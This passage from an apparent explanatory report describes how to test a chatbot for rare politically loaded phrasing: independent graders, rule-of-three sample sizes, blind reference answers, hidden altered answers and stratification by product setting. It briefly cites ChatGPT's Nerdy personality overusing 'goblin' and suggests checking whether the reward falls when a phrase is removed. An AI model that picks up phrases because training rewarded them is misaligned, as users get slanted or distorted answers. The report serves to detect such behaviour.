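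A second grader helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if both graders flag every mention of race, the second will repeat the first one's mistakes. The second grader should therefore come from a different developer, and people should make the final decision.

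The published validations are too small to establish the accuracy assumed here. Fu and colleagues used 100 answers, Gupta and colleagues used 40 transcripts, and *Poli-Bias* used 50 pairs. A grader that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless answers could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1%, it would need to raise none on 300.

### How many clean answers are enough

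That calculation uses the "rule of three". If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate when no cases are found. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 answers with no cases.

If the grader catches only 90% of cases, the evaluator needs about 33,000 answers (30,000/0.9). One confirmed case raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For 30,000 answers, that is 1.6 in 10,000.

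The answers must also be independent. An evaluator who asks 1,000 questions 30 times each has 30,000 answers, but if the wording depends entirely on the question, only 1,000 of them count as independent. The upper limit is then 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000.

### A full test

An evaluator could combine these methods in a test with 33,000 different technical questions. The questions should come from real users and include coding and mathematics, which several studies of political slant and of preference data have excluded. The evaluator would leave out questions that ask about politics but keep a mix of politically sensitive and neutral subjects. If politically sensitive subjects are more common in the sample than in real use, the evaluator must adjust the final rate to correct for this.

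Two specialists with different politics would prepare reference answers to perhaps 500 of the questions before seeing the chatbot's answers. They would record the correct result, the facts a good answer must include and any political terms it needs. Slanted selection of facts is detectable only on these questions, so finding none would put an upper limit of 0.6% on its rate.

The chatbot would answer every question in a new conversation with memory off. Grading would have two stages. First, a word list and an LLM grader would flag suspicious passages. With the error rates assumed above, they would flag about 330 harmless answers and, if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about three real cases, which is few enough for people to read. Then a specialist would decide whether each flagged passage was needed, and five raters of mixed politics would decide whether it was loaded.

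The evaluator should also hide some altered answers among the real ones, half with a left-wing slogan and half with a matching right-wing one. The share of each half that the graders catch is their sensitivity for that side. If they catch fewer than expected, the evaluator needs a larger sample.

Evaluators notice an answer because it contains the phrase, so each confirmed case needs a new test. The evaluator could ask the chatbot the same question 200 more times with its usual system prompt and 200 times without it, which would help separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training.

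Evaluators should also break results down by product setting, including personality, memory, web search and coding tools. A random sample of all traffic may include too few answers from rarely used settings. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced most of the chatbot's mentions of goblins but only 2.5% of its responses, so a random sample of 33,000 answers would include about 825 from that personality. If none of those contained political wording, evaluators could conclude only that the rate in that setting was probably below about 0.4%. They should instead sample the same number of answers from each setting.

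A developer could then search the fine-tuning and preference data for the phrase, as OpenAI did for "goblin". It could also delete the phrase from an answer and check whether the reward falls. Comparing versions of the model saved during training could show when the model began overusing the phrase. Outsiders can do most of the earlier steps but usually can't trace a phrase to its source.

| Step | What outsiders can do | What the developer can do |
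|---|---|---|
| Sample real questions | Use public collections, which may be out of date | Use current traffic, with privacy safeguards |
| Obtain reference answers and blind ratings | Everything | Everything |
| Compare product settings | Test the settings that users can choose | Test every setting and see how much traffic it has |
| Remove the system prompt | Only if the developer offers the same model without it | Everything |
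| Compare the base and tuned models | Only if both are public | Everything |
| Examine internal features | Only if the model's parameters are public | Everything |
| Search the training data | Only if the data are public, as with OLMo 3 | Everything |
| Test the reward for a phrase | Only if the reward model is public | Everything |
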